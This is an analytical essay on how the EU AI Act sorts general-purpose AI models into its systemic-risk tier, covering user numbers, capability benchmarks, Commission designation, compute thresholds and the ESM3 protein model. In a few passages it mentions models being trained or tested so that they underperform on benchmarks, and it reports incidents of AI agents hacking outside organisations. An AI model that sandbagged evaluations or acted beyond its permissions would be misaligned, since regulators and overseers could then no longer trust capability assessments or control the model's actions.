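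Their scheme would need two thresholds. They expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, and suggest that user numbers should affect classification only when they reach the millions. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports. This is a large gap in the proposal, because the Act places its duties on model developers and the scheme also depends on everyone who hosts the models.

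### Whether popularity indicates risk

Google had raised several of these difficulties in its October 2023 lobbying paper. It argued that user numbers vary over time and become known only after release, and that it was unclear how to count the users of a model that ran in many applications. It also argued that the numbers were uninformative, because a system with few users could have large effects if they made decisions in critical sectors, while millions of people might use another for trivial tasks. It added that people with bad intentions would look for a system that suited them, whether or not it was popular.

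Google had a commercial interest in avoiding a user threshold, but its points about timing and counting are sound, and the presidency had conceded part of the counting problem. Google's argument about risk is weaker, because it shows that a user threshold would miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones, which is true of any simple proxy. Google also accepted that harm from known risks might become more likely as use grows, but it held that harmful capabilities come first and that scale alone does not create the danger.

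Röttger and colleagues disagree on that last point. They describe harms that appear only when very many people use the same model. A chatbot that leans slightly towards one side of a political question has a negligible effect on any one conversation, but could shift public opinion across millions of them. They make the same case for racial and gender stereotypes, the spread of one country's cultural norms, and misinformation. A model can cause these harms without being especially capable and without anyone misusing it.

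The number of users becomes known only after release. That matters less for harms of this kind, which also build up gradually after release. It matters much more for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because a single user may be enough to cause the harm and the time to test is before release. Röttger and colleagues themselves consider the risks from reach less severe and write that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", though they add that these risks are almost certainly materialising already.

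A user threshold would also have subjected popular models to duties designed mainly for other dangers. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, does not reduce political bias. Röttger and colleagues think most of the duties are general enough to cover bias, but they acknowledge that the tier would cover more companies and the regulator would need a second kind of expertise.

The EU has since imposed duties on ChatGPT based on its user numbers, but under the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had disclosed an average of about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The company must assess risks to elections,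 minors and mental wellbeing every year and submit to independent audits. These duties apply from January 2027, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

The count covers only people who use ChatGPT to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that these are a fraction of its EU users, and that it remains unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. The designation also applies only to the service, so it does not cover other companies' products that use the same models.

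## Capability evaluations as a trigger

The first route into the AI Act's stricter tier depends on what a model can do rather than how many people use it. Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose AI model belongs in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

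The presidency of the Council of the European Union used this wording in its draft of 28 November 2023, and it reached the final Act unchanged. The wording does not specify whether the provider, the Commission or an outside laboratory should carry out the evaluation. It also leaves unclear whether a model enters the tier when it acquires the capabilities or only once somebody has measured them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take the first view, so the extra duties apply from the moment a model meets the condition. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission intends to enforce the rules.

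### A bar set by other models

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so a model's status depends on what other companies have released. The definition does not specify which capabilities count, so it is unclear whether a model qualifies if it equals the leaders in chemistry but trails them in programming. "Most advanced" could mean the single best model, the top five or every company's current flagship. The definition also leaves open how close a match must be, although the same model can score differently from one run of a test to the next.

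Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities must mean advanced abilities, because the Act links them to benchmark performance and large amounts of compute. They reject a broader reading, though they would welcome its result, in which ordinary abilities such as writing text and generating images are enough because the most advanced models have them. They seem right to reject it, since almost every language model would then qualify and the tier would no longer single out the most advanced ones.

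The wording closely resembles a British government definition of "frontier AI" from 2023, which covered models that match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". The resemblance suggests, but doesn't prove, that the EU drafters borrowed the phrase. The British government later removed the word "today's", which the EU definition never contained. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) interprets the removal to mean that the frontier moves as models improve.

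An invented example shows how a moving frontier affects a model that doesn't change. Suppose everyone agrees on one benchmark with a maximum score of 100. In the first year, the leading models are A with 82 points, B with 80, C with 74 and D with 60. In the second year, two new models appear, E with 95 and F with 93, and the older models stay the same. The table lists the models that have high-impact capabilities under three possible meanings of the definition.

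| What a model must achieve | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| The best score | A | E |
| A score within ten points of the best | A, B, C | E, F |
| One of the three best scores | A, B, C | E, F, A |

Model C qualifies under two of these meanings in the first year and under none in the second, although its capabilities have not changed. Whether Model A qualifies in the second year depends on the meaning chosen. A new model that scored 84 in the second year would miss the ten-point bar despite outscoring every model available a year earlier.

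Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem" and regard it as a defect, because a model can lose its status while its risks and uses stay the same. They add that if progress stalls and many models perform about equally well, nobody can say which are the most advanced.

The November draft suggests one argument for a relative bar. The presidency defined a model with systemic risk as one with high-impact capabilities "as outputs may not be known and understood" when the developer builds and releases it. If the concern is that people don't yet understand a model, it is reasonable to concentrate on the newest and strongest ones, because people have had the least time to learn how they behave. By 6 December the negotiators had dropped that definition but kept the relative bar. The argument is much weaker for dangers that remain after people understand a model. For example, a model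 that can help someone produce a pathogen does not become safer when a stronger competitor is released.

### Google's comparison with crash tests

In its October 2023 lobbying paper, Google argued in detail for classifying models by evaluation. It preferred no additional tier, but if legislators insisted on one, it wanted them to base it on tests of what a model produces. It compared models to cars, which testers crash instead of "assessing details of their production".

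Google argued that the strongest models stand out by outperforming others across a wide range of tasks, and that new abilities may bring new risks. A law meant to address those risks should therefore be based on direct measures of ability. Google also thought that evaluations could reveal unidentified risks and would give developers credit for their safety features, which a count of operations or users cannot do.

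Google opposed writing the tests into the law. It wrote that if legislators had already fixed particular tools for measuring capabilities, those tools would certainly have been out of date by then. It proposed that the Act state the objective of addressing new risks from new capabilities, and that the evaluations, thresholds and safeguards be developed and kept current through voluntary codes or similar forums.

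Google conceded that capability evaluations were "not commonly established or defined" and would require experts, companies and regulators to work closely together. It also acknowledged that capability is not the same as risk. A less capable model could be more dangerous if someone used it in a sensitive area, or if the developer released it in a form that let users remove its safety filters.

Google wanted evaluations to take account of safeguards, whereas Article 51(1)(a) concerns capabilities. The comparison with cars supports the kind of test Google wanted, because a crash test shows what happens to the passengers with the seat belts and airbags in place. A capability benchmark is closer to a measurement of the car's top speed.

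This difference has since been disputed. Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities alone should not be enough for classification, because a highly capable model might pose no systemic risk, for instance if its guardrails were nearly perfect. The European Commission's guidelines accept that a highly capable model may exceptionally pose no systemic risk, but not because of its provider's safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risks, and that the safeguards are part of how the provider must deal with them. The Commission's position is stronger, because a provider exempted from the tier for its safeguards would also be exempt from the legal duty to maintain them.

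A more serious weakness of Google's plan is that the codes would have settled which models were in scope as well as how to test them. The companies most likely to face the extra duties would therefore have helped decide whether those duties applied to them. The Parliament's co-rapporteurs also wanted benchmark performance to count, as one of their four criteria, but they wanted the boundary set in the Act itself rather than in the codes.

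### Why evaluation could not work alone

The immediate obstacle in autumn 2023 was the lack of an agreed test. The presidency had told the governments this in October, and Google, a leading developer, identified the same gap in its paper. Legislators therefore could not set a pass mark, although they could describe the result they wanted from a test.

Timing was another difficulty, because training compute can be estimated before a model exists, but a benchmark score requires a model to test. Koessler and colleagues value compute as an early filter for this reason, although they consider capabilities the better guide to risk. Forecasts of a model's scores based on smaller or earlier models are unreliable. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the prediction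 of capabilities from scaling laws as "still elusive".

Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. According to Hobbhahn and colleagues, most of the best results on one widely used benchmark came from elaborate setups, such as showing the model 32 solved examples and choosing the best of eight attempts. On tasks with many steps, the score depends on which software tools the model can use. Specialists call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability or that the tester failed to elicit it, and a provider hoping to stay out of the stricter tier has little reason to try hard.

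A provider could object to the choice of benchmark, the testing conditions or the models used for comparison, and the definition would give a court little help to settle the dispute. Even some critics of compute thresholds consider legal certainty more important than a close fit to risk. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, argues that training compute is a poor measure of danger, but also that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation.

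The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December required only providers in the stricter tier to evaluate their models, which created another problem for a capability trigger. A provider outside that tier must still document the results of its evaluations, but it has no express duty to produce the standardised evidence that might bring its model into it.

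### Compute as a stand-in

The negotiators kept capability evaluation as the legal test and added a compute threshold to stand in for it until there was an agreed way to measure capabilities. In the cover note to the November draft, the presidency told the governments that the proposal "initially classifies" models by two quantitative thresholds, training compute and business users, but in the articles themselves the compute threshold never replaced the capability test.

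The November articles allowed the Commission only to update the thresholds. The December text also allowed it to "supplement benchmarks and indicators" as technology changed, which made the test easier to develop later, and the final Act kept this power. Recital 111 likewise treats the compute figure as an initial threshold, to which the Commission should add benchmarks and indicators of capability.

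Koessler and colleagues later recommended a similar combination for AI regulation in general. Training compute would identify models that deserve a closer look, and the capabilities found would determine whether the developer had to take additional safety measures. Under the Act, a model that passes 10^25 FLOP instead goes straight into the stricter tier, and nobody has to examine its capabilities first unless the provider contests the classification.

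### The Commission's 2025 guidelines

According to the guidelines it published in July 2025, the European Commission is to specify in delegated acts the tools and methods for assessing high-impact capabilities. It had not yet done so at that time. Until it does, a provider has to notify the Commission under the guidelines only if its model meets the compute threshold or is a sufficiently large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

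If a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, it satisfies Article 51(1)(a), and on the Commission's reading the extra duties apply at once. But its provider has no official test to run and, under the guidelines, does not have to notify the Commission. A cautious provider might do so anyway, while one that disputed the extra duties could plausibly argue that nobody had established what its model was supposed to match.

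The European Commission has gone further in its public explanations towards treating the compute threshold as the rule rather than as a proxy for capability. Its *General FAQ* calls the capability route the "compute threshold condition", although it then correctly describes the condition as having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

For now, capability evaluations are more useful for getting a model out of the tier than for putting one in. A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model still lacks high-impact capabilities. The guidelines call for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly recommend other information that bears on capability, such as the number of parameters, training techniques, the tools the model is expected to use and how much text it can handle at once.

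The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", a level it expects to rise. This argument might therefore fail for Model C from the invented example in the first year but succeed for an identical model notified in the second. In making this judgment, the Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

Providers of individually designated models can request a reassessment. The guidelines describe no equivalent for a model that was correctly classified through its capabilities but has since fallen behind newer models. If the capability threshold rises above such a model, its provider may have no obvious way to remove it from the tier.

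### A method for measuring high-impact capabilities

Hobbhahn and colleagues make the most developed proposal for filling the gap. Their study is one of six external studies on general-purpose models that the Joint Research Centre (2025) published in October of that year, after organising a pool of experts to support the Act's implementation. The studies do not represent the Commission's position.

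Hobbhahn and colleagues take benchmark scores for more than 30 models, put the scores on a common scale, and apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. They interpret this combination as a measure of general capability. The regulator chooses a reference model that it considers just capable enough for the tier, and any model with an equal or higher combined score counts as having high-impact capabilities.

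Their worked example uses four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA-diamond has questions that can take a human expert more than half an hour. The other two are HumanEval, which tests programming, and the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark. To get the combined score, they write each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, take a weighted sum of the four, and subtract 5.25.

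In the illustration, the reference model is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and the resulting threshold is 0.99. The table lists the weights and shows them applied to two invented models.

| | Weight | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 70% | 66% |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 50% | 42% |
| MATH level 5 | 2.30 | 55% | 47% |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 90% | 85% |
| Combined score | | 1.25 | 0.60 |
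| High-impact capabilities, with GPT-4o as the reference | | Yes | No |

Small developers would not have to run every test. Using illustrative thresholds, a model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded at the first step, and one that scored below 40% on GPQA-diamond or 45% on the mathematics test would be excluded at the second. Model Y passes both steps but fails on the combined score. The full set would also include samples from two harder benchmarks, one in which a model repairs real software and one in which it carries out machine-learning projects. As a rule of thumb, a benchmark is too burdensome if it costs more than $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

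The method specifies which abilities count, how to combine them and how to run the tests, all of which the definition leaves open. But it does not determine which models are the most advanced. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the authorities, as a matter of law, policy and risk. If the authorities chose a stronger reference that raised the threshold to 1.5, model X would fall below it without any change in its scores. The regulator's decision would still be contestable, but everyone could see it and check the arithmetic.

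Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that the bar will move and recommend revising the tests, thresholds and instructions every six months, partly because benchmarks eventually stop distinguishing between leading models. They thought this might already have happened to HumanEval by May 2025, and they would retire a test once the three best models came within one percentage point of the maximum score. Revising so often would be awkward with delegated acts, which the Parliament and the Council have time to examine and can block.

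They also expect some companies to cheat, for example by training a model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks or by testing it halfheartedly. They would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, let the regulator use hidden questions, and give precedence to the regulator's result if the regulator got a much better score with the same methods. They rely on reputation too, since customers may take a low score as a sign of a poor model. This should deter companies that sell their models on performance more than those whose customers care mainly about price.

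Hobbhahn and colleagues found the method robust when they removed individual benchmarks or models from the data. But they warn that the meaning of the combined score is not yet fully clear, and that the underlying patterns may shift as new models and benchmarks appear. They also do not address whether the method would be a suitable legal tool for placing models in the tier.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), in the same collection, applies similar ideas to the question of whether a model is general-purpose at all, which decides whether even the basic duties apply. A version presented as *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* measures ability in four areas, including comprehension and logical reasoning, and combines the results into a single measure of generality. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks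 in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) covers safety benchmarks, which are closer to Google's crash tests.

The Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By early December 2026, there was no public record of a model entering the stricter tier because of a capability evaluation alone. That may be because few models have needed this route, since a developer that matches the leaders has usually used enough compute to cross the threshold anyway.

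## Designation by the Commission as a trigger

Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can place a model in the stricter tier even if the model used less than 10^25 FLOP and nobody has tested it against the leading models. It can do so on its own initiative or after a qualified alert.

The Act also uses the word "designate" for a simpler case, where the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk whose provider never notified it. The Commission can then designate the model, which closes a gap in enforcement. The power in Article 51(1)(b) instead brings in models whose providers had no duty to notify the Commission.

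### From alert to decision

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms and may not work for AI providers or have contracts with them. The Commission's membership list includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the proposal for measuring high-impact capabilities, and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson.

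Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the scientific panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk tier. In either case, the panel must set out the facts and its reasons.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all members, or 31 on a full panel, to approve an alert. Members can prepare one at any time, but the regulation provides pay only for work the AI Office requests. They have no direct access to a provider's data. The member leading a task needs the backing of a third of the panel to ask for it, and the AI Office can refuse. Experts who are concerned about a model may therefore have to persuade their colleagues using only public information.

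Once it has a complete alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand measures from the provider. Otherwise it closes the alert. Neither this regulation nor Article 52 sets a time limit for designation itself.

Article 52 links designation only to alerts about a concrete risk. It does not mention alerts that a model meets the conditions for the tier, though these would seem a more natural basis for designation. The presidency of the Council of the European Union had already drafted the link this way on 28 November 2023. The omission should matter little in practice, because the Commission can read such an alert and then designate the model on its own initiative.

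A provider can ask the European Commission to reassess a designated model, at the earliest six months after the designation and then at intervals of at least six months. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision, such as the release of far more capable models. A provider whose only objection is that the designation was wrong from the start has no new reasons and would have to go to court. The Commission must take a request into account but does not have to reassess the model.

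The right to request reassessment came late in the drafting. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* of 6 December 2023 did not contain it. Read literally, that text required a provider to notify the Commission that the AI Office had placed its model in the tier, and allowed the provider to object in the same notification. This arrangement was left over from the November numbering. The final Act limits notification and rebuttal to models with high-impact capabilities and gives designated models the reassessment procedure instead.

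### What designation adds and what it costs

Recital 111 of the Act gives a good reason for this route, which is that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release, or once companies have started building on it. If users discover that a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP can find and exploit software flaws as well as the leading models, the Commission can designate the model even though its training compute is still below the 10^25 threshold.

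Designation can also take account of a model's impact. A compute threshold treats two models trained with the same amount of compute alike, even if a handful of laboratories use one and thousands of businesses use the other.

One drawback of designation is delay. A developer can often tell before training ends that a model will pass the compute threshold, but the designation process will usually begin after release, when somebody notices a problem. The extra duties start only when the Commission makes its decision. If the model's weights are downloadable, that may be too late to control who has a copy.

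The Commission must also gather the evidence for adding a model to the stricter tier, often with little information from the developer. An alert helps, because Article 90 then lets the Commission use its powers over model providers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". Without an alert, the November draft let the Commission evaluate models for systemic risks only if they were already in that tier, so this power would have been of little help in deciding whether to add another.

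The Commission is also short of staff. Euronews reported in August 2026 that the Commission was competing with private companies for AI specialists and planned to rely partly on the panel and on outside safety firms.

Designation gives providers less legal certainty than a compute threshold does. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria, and the Act does not weight them or set a minimum number that a model must meet. Suppose one model used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and performs unremarkably on benchmarks, while another used a third as much compute and matches the leading models at programming. The second seems the stronger candidate for designation, but neither provider could predict with certainty whether the Commission would designate its model.

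There is also no detailed timetable for the designation decision. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider facing a fine at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and access to the Commission's file, but its rules cover only fines and model evaluations, not designation. General EU law still protects the provider in a designation case, but the Commission has not yet specified how.

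### How three criteria became seven

The annex to the November draft listed three criteria, and eight days later the list had more than doubled. The table gives the seven criteria in the final version, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Annex XIII*, and traces them through the two drafts.

| Final Annex XIII | 28 November 2023 | 6 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Yes, as an alternative to data | Yes |
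| (b) Quality or size of the dataset, measured for example in tokens (the small units into which developers split data) | Yes, as an alternative to parameters | Yes |
| (c) Training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by other variables such as estimated cost, time or energy use | Cost only | Yes |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text or images; the state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each type; and specific kinds of input and output, such as biological sequences | No | Yes |
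| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use | Benchmarks only | Yes |
| (f) High impact on the internal market through reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | No, reach was a separate route | Yes, with the presumption in brackets |
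| (g) Number of registered end users | No | Yes |

The negotiators did not explain the additions one by one, but a draft recital in the December text helps explain them. It states that a model's autonomy, its access to tools and "novel or combined modalities" (new types of input and output, or new mixtures of them) influence systemic risk. All three also appear in the enlarged annex. The recital also lists dangers such as lower barriers to developing biological weapons, stronger cyberattacks and models that copy themselves.

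Listing biological sequences, the strings of letters that represent proteins or DNA, fits the concern about weapons. The reference to thresholds for each type of output matters because a leading image or biology model may need much less training compute than a leading language model, so a single figure set with language models in mind could miss it.

The additions on autonomy and tools are suited to models that take actions as well as answer questions. A model that can run software and pursue a task for hours may be more dangerous than one with the same test scores that only writes text. The number of tasks a model can do without more training, and how well it learns new ones, are signs of broad ability, which a high score on a single benchmark does not establish.

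Because compute is also among the criteria for designating models below the compute threshold, the Commission can give weight to how close a model came to it. When a developer has disclosed little, the Commission can estimate compute from substitutes such as training cost. For example, at the rental price that Heim and Koessler assume, $5 million would pay for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at full speed. The final two criteria concern a model's reach, which the negotiators had just removed as a separate trigger.

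The December recital also mentions how a developer releases a model and whether users can remove its guardrails, but neither factor is in the annex. The omission is curious because a provider can withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission could probably still consider these factors in its overall assessment, because the annex lists what it must take into account without excluding other factors.

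### Who decides, and who can change the criteria

The November and December drafts named two different decision-makers. One article put a model in the tier "based on a decision of the AI Office", while the next gave the Commission the power to designate. In the governance chapter, the presidency often wrote "[Commission/AI Office]" and left the choice for later. The final Act names the Commission in both articles.

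The practical difference is modest, because the presidency had already planned to house the AI Office within the Commission, which would hold the enforcement powers and entrust the work to the Office. But the final wording makes clear who answers for a decision, which could matter for American models. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the US administration might treat enforcement of the Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

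National governments have no vote on individual models. In November the presidency proposed that the AI Board, on which each member state has a representative, should give opinions on qualified alerts. Under Article 90, the Commission must inform the Board before using its powers to follow up on an alert, but does not need the Board's consent.

The Council and the Parliament disagreed more openly about future changes to the criteria. The presidency's note of 28 November listed six places in the Act where the Council wanted implementing acts and the Parliament wanted delegated acts. Two concerned the stricter tier, one covering updates to the compute threshold and the other updates to the annex of designation criteria. The presidency asked the governments which of the six they could accept as delegated acts.

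The Commission submits a draft implementing act of this kind to a committee of national officials, who can block it by a qualified majority. The Parliament has no veto. The Commission adopts a delegated act itself, but either the Parliament or the Council can then stop it from taking effect. The Parliament's option would replace the governments' committee vote with a veto in the Council and give the Parliament a veto too.

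By 6 December the Parliament had won on both the threshold and the criteria, but the Council did better on other items on the list. The December text kept implementing acts for approving codes of practice, and the Commission's 2026 rules on fines are also an implementing regulation.

Article 52 now empowers the Commission to amend Annex XIII by "specifying and updating the criteria". The Commission could add a criterion on downloadable weights, for instance, but it could not use this power to designate a model that is not general-purpose, because Article 51 itself sets that limit and a delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law.

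### ESM3, a protein model below the threshold

That limit is central to the best-developed case for using the power. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, May 2026) examines a family of models that EvolutionaryScale built to design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional shape or its function, and ESM3 predicts what is missing. This lets researchers try out thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory.

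Qureshi and colleagues worry that the same ability could help someone design a biological weapon. They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. They think its provider should have to assess and reduce these risks, for example by restricting access.

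Their argument relies on small gains multiplying. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps, and so about a 0.8% chance of completing all seven. If a model raises the chance to 60% at four of the steps, the overall chance roughly doubles, to 1.6%. But if one of the other steps, such as obtaining the materials, is close to impossible, the overall chance stays tiny however much the model helps with the rest.

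The evidence for ESM3's contribution is thin. Qureshi and colleagues based their ratings on the model's documentation and their own judgement, and acknowledge that they did not measure anything. They also cite researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. Such evidence might justify an evaluation, but would be a weak basis for a contested designation.

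Their compute figure also needs correcting. They report that training the smallest variant, with 1.4 billion parameters, on 771 billion tokens took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The table applies this rule to the three variants, assuming each went through 771 billion tokens once.

| Variant | Parameters | Access | Estimated training compute |
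|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.4 billion | Free to download for research | 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Medium | 7 billion | Through the company's API | 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Large | 98 billion | Through the company's API | 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP |

The figure of 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP very probably belongs to the large model, which would have reached it in two or three passes through the data, while the small model would have needed about 165. Qureshi and colleagues concentrate on the small model, which anyone can run without supervision, whereas the company screens use of the larger two with safety filters. The small model is therefore the easiest to misuse, yet training it probably took less than a thousandth of the compute that triggers the presumption.

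A low compute total would not prevent designation, since this route exists for models below the threshold. It is harder to establish that ESM3 is a general-purpose model, as Article 51 requires. Such a model must show "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 can generate protein sequences, predict their structure, work backwards from a structure to a sequence and label a protein's function. Whether these are distinct tasks or variations on a single task depends on how broadly one reads the definition.

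Some of the Act's text supports the broader reading. Under Recital 98, models count as significantly general if they have at least a billion parameters and are trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, and even the small version of ESM3 has more than a billion parameters. Annex XIII also explicitly mentions biological sequences. That mention is weaker evidence than it appears, because the drafters may have been thinking of a language model that can read and write protein sequences alongside ordinary text.

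The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. Their rough test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission justifies the second condition by the range of things that language makes possible, such as communicating and reasoning. Its examples of models outside the definition include one trained specifically to model physical systems. ESM3 does not handle human language, and its small variant probably fails the compute test as well, although Qureshi and colleagues count it as passing.

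If ESM3 did qualify as general-purpose, the Commission would still have to find its capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 cannot hold a conversation or write a program, so a comparison across all tasks would rule it out. Annex XIII refers to thresholds for each type of output, however, so the Commission could argue for comparing ESM3 with other biology models instead. ESM3 dates from 2024 and would then have to match newer biology models.

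Qureshi and colleagues accept that the Act does not currently appear to regulate ESM3 meaningfully, but they consider designation under a broader reading of the Act the easiest short-term remedy, preferably together with new guidelines. The Commission could depart from the existing guidelines because they are non-binding and call for case-by-case assessment. But the provider would quote them in court, so the Commission would do better to revise them first.

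Their more thorough remedy is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not. This would settle the legal question for biological models but require new legislation. They also suggest adding such models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, which would address transfers abroad but not misuse within the EU.

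### Designations up to December 2026

By early December 2026, there was no public record that the Commission had designated any model, including ESM3, under Article 51(1)(b), or that the scientific panel had issued a qualified alert. The Commission mentioned neither on its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to business confidentiality, so any designation should soon become public.

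The route has had little time to produce results, since the panel has existed for only six months and the Commission's enforcement powers for four. The panel and the Commission have also been busy with the largest developers. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Those companies' leading models almost certainly exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission does not need to designate them.

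## Training compute as a trigger and how the presumption works

The presumption at 10^25 FLOP takes effect without a Commission decision, unlike designation. Researchers worked out much of the case for such a rule in 2023, before the negotiators agreed on one.

### The case for compute in 2023

In July 2023, the paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues) proposed rules for "frontier AI", meaning foundation models that might be capable enough to severely endanger public safety. Its Appendix A considers how a law could define such models. Anderljung and colleagues wanted the rules to cover development as well as release, so a developer had to know before building a model whether the rules would apply to it. This favoured a definition based on inputs such as data, algorithms and compute over one based on what the finished model can do.

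Nobody had a rigorous way to predict whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities, and Anderljung and colleagues made no firm recommendation on which models to cover. Their simplest option was to cover every foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 FLOP. They also considered this rule objective, and a developer could apply it in advance because AI companies already plan the compute for a training run carefully, for technical and financial reasons. They estimated that 10^26 FLOP of compute would cost around $100 million or more, so a developer that crosses the threshold can probably afford to comply.

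The main drawback they saw was that better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so increasingly capable models would fall below a fixed threshold. They suggested lowering the threshold using a formula tied to new models' benchmark results, much as some US laws adjust sums of money for inflation. The AI Act has no such formula. Article 51 instead requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. A Commission fact page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the figure as "currently under review".

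Anderljung and colleagues also considered covering only models likely to outperform the best ones already shown to be safe. Such a rule would keep up with progress, but unlike a compute threshold, it would require a regulator to judge whether a new algorithm or dataset made a planned model riskier than its predecessors. That judgement could depend on highly sensitive company information.

In October 2023, the science-policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales published a paper written for the AI Act negotiations. *RCG Position Paper* (Bas, 2023) proposed that the Act define a subset of foundation models, initially by compute, and place especially strict duties on their developers. Bas argued that this would reduce the burden on smaller developers, and that a rule covering only a handful of companies could be stricter. He suggested starting at 10^24 FLOP, which only seven existing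 models exceeded.

Bas also pointed out that the Parliament's June text already contained provisions that such a rule could build on. It required providers to document the computing power used in training, and the proposed AI Office to publish guidelines on what counted as a "large training run". No duties depended on those guidelines, but Bas thought they would matter more if the Act attached consequences to them.

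Bas expected pressure to lower the threshold as algorithms improved and to raise it as experience with existing models grew, whereas Anderljung and colleagues' formula would only lower it. He acknowledged that some specialised systems, such as those for drug discovery, carry significant risks with much less compute, and he wanted other benchmarks alongside the threshold.

It is unclear how much either paper influenced the presidency, which proposed its own compute threshold in October. But the papers' argument about advance planning also appears in the final Act. According to Recital 112, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, developers allocate compute before training and can therefore know early whether a model will cross the threshold.

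Heim and Koessler later added that a developer can tune a model to score lower on a benchmark without making it much less capable, but that cutting training compute while using the same methods produces a weaker model. They also argued that data-centre operators could verify how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or training data. The first argument depends on methods staying the same. Methods do improve, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion.

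### Counting the operations

For many language models, the rule of thumb applied to ESM3 gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error, which takes about four more.

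The table applies the formula to two models.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
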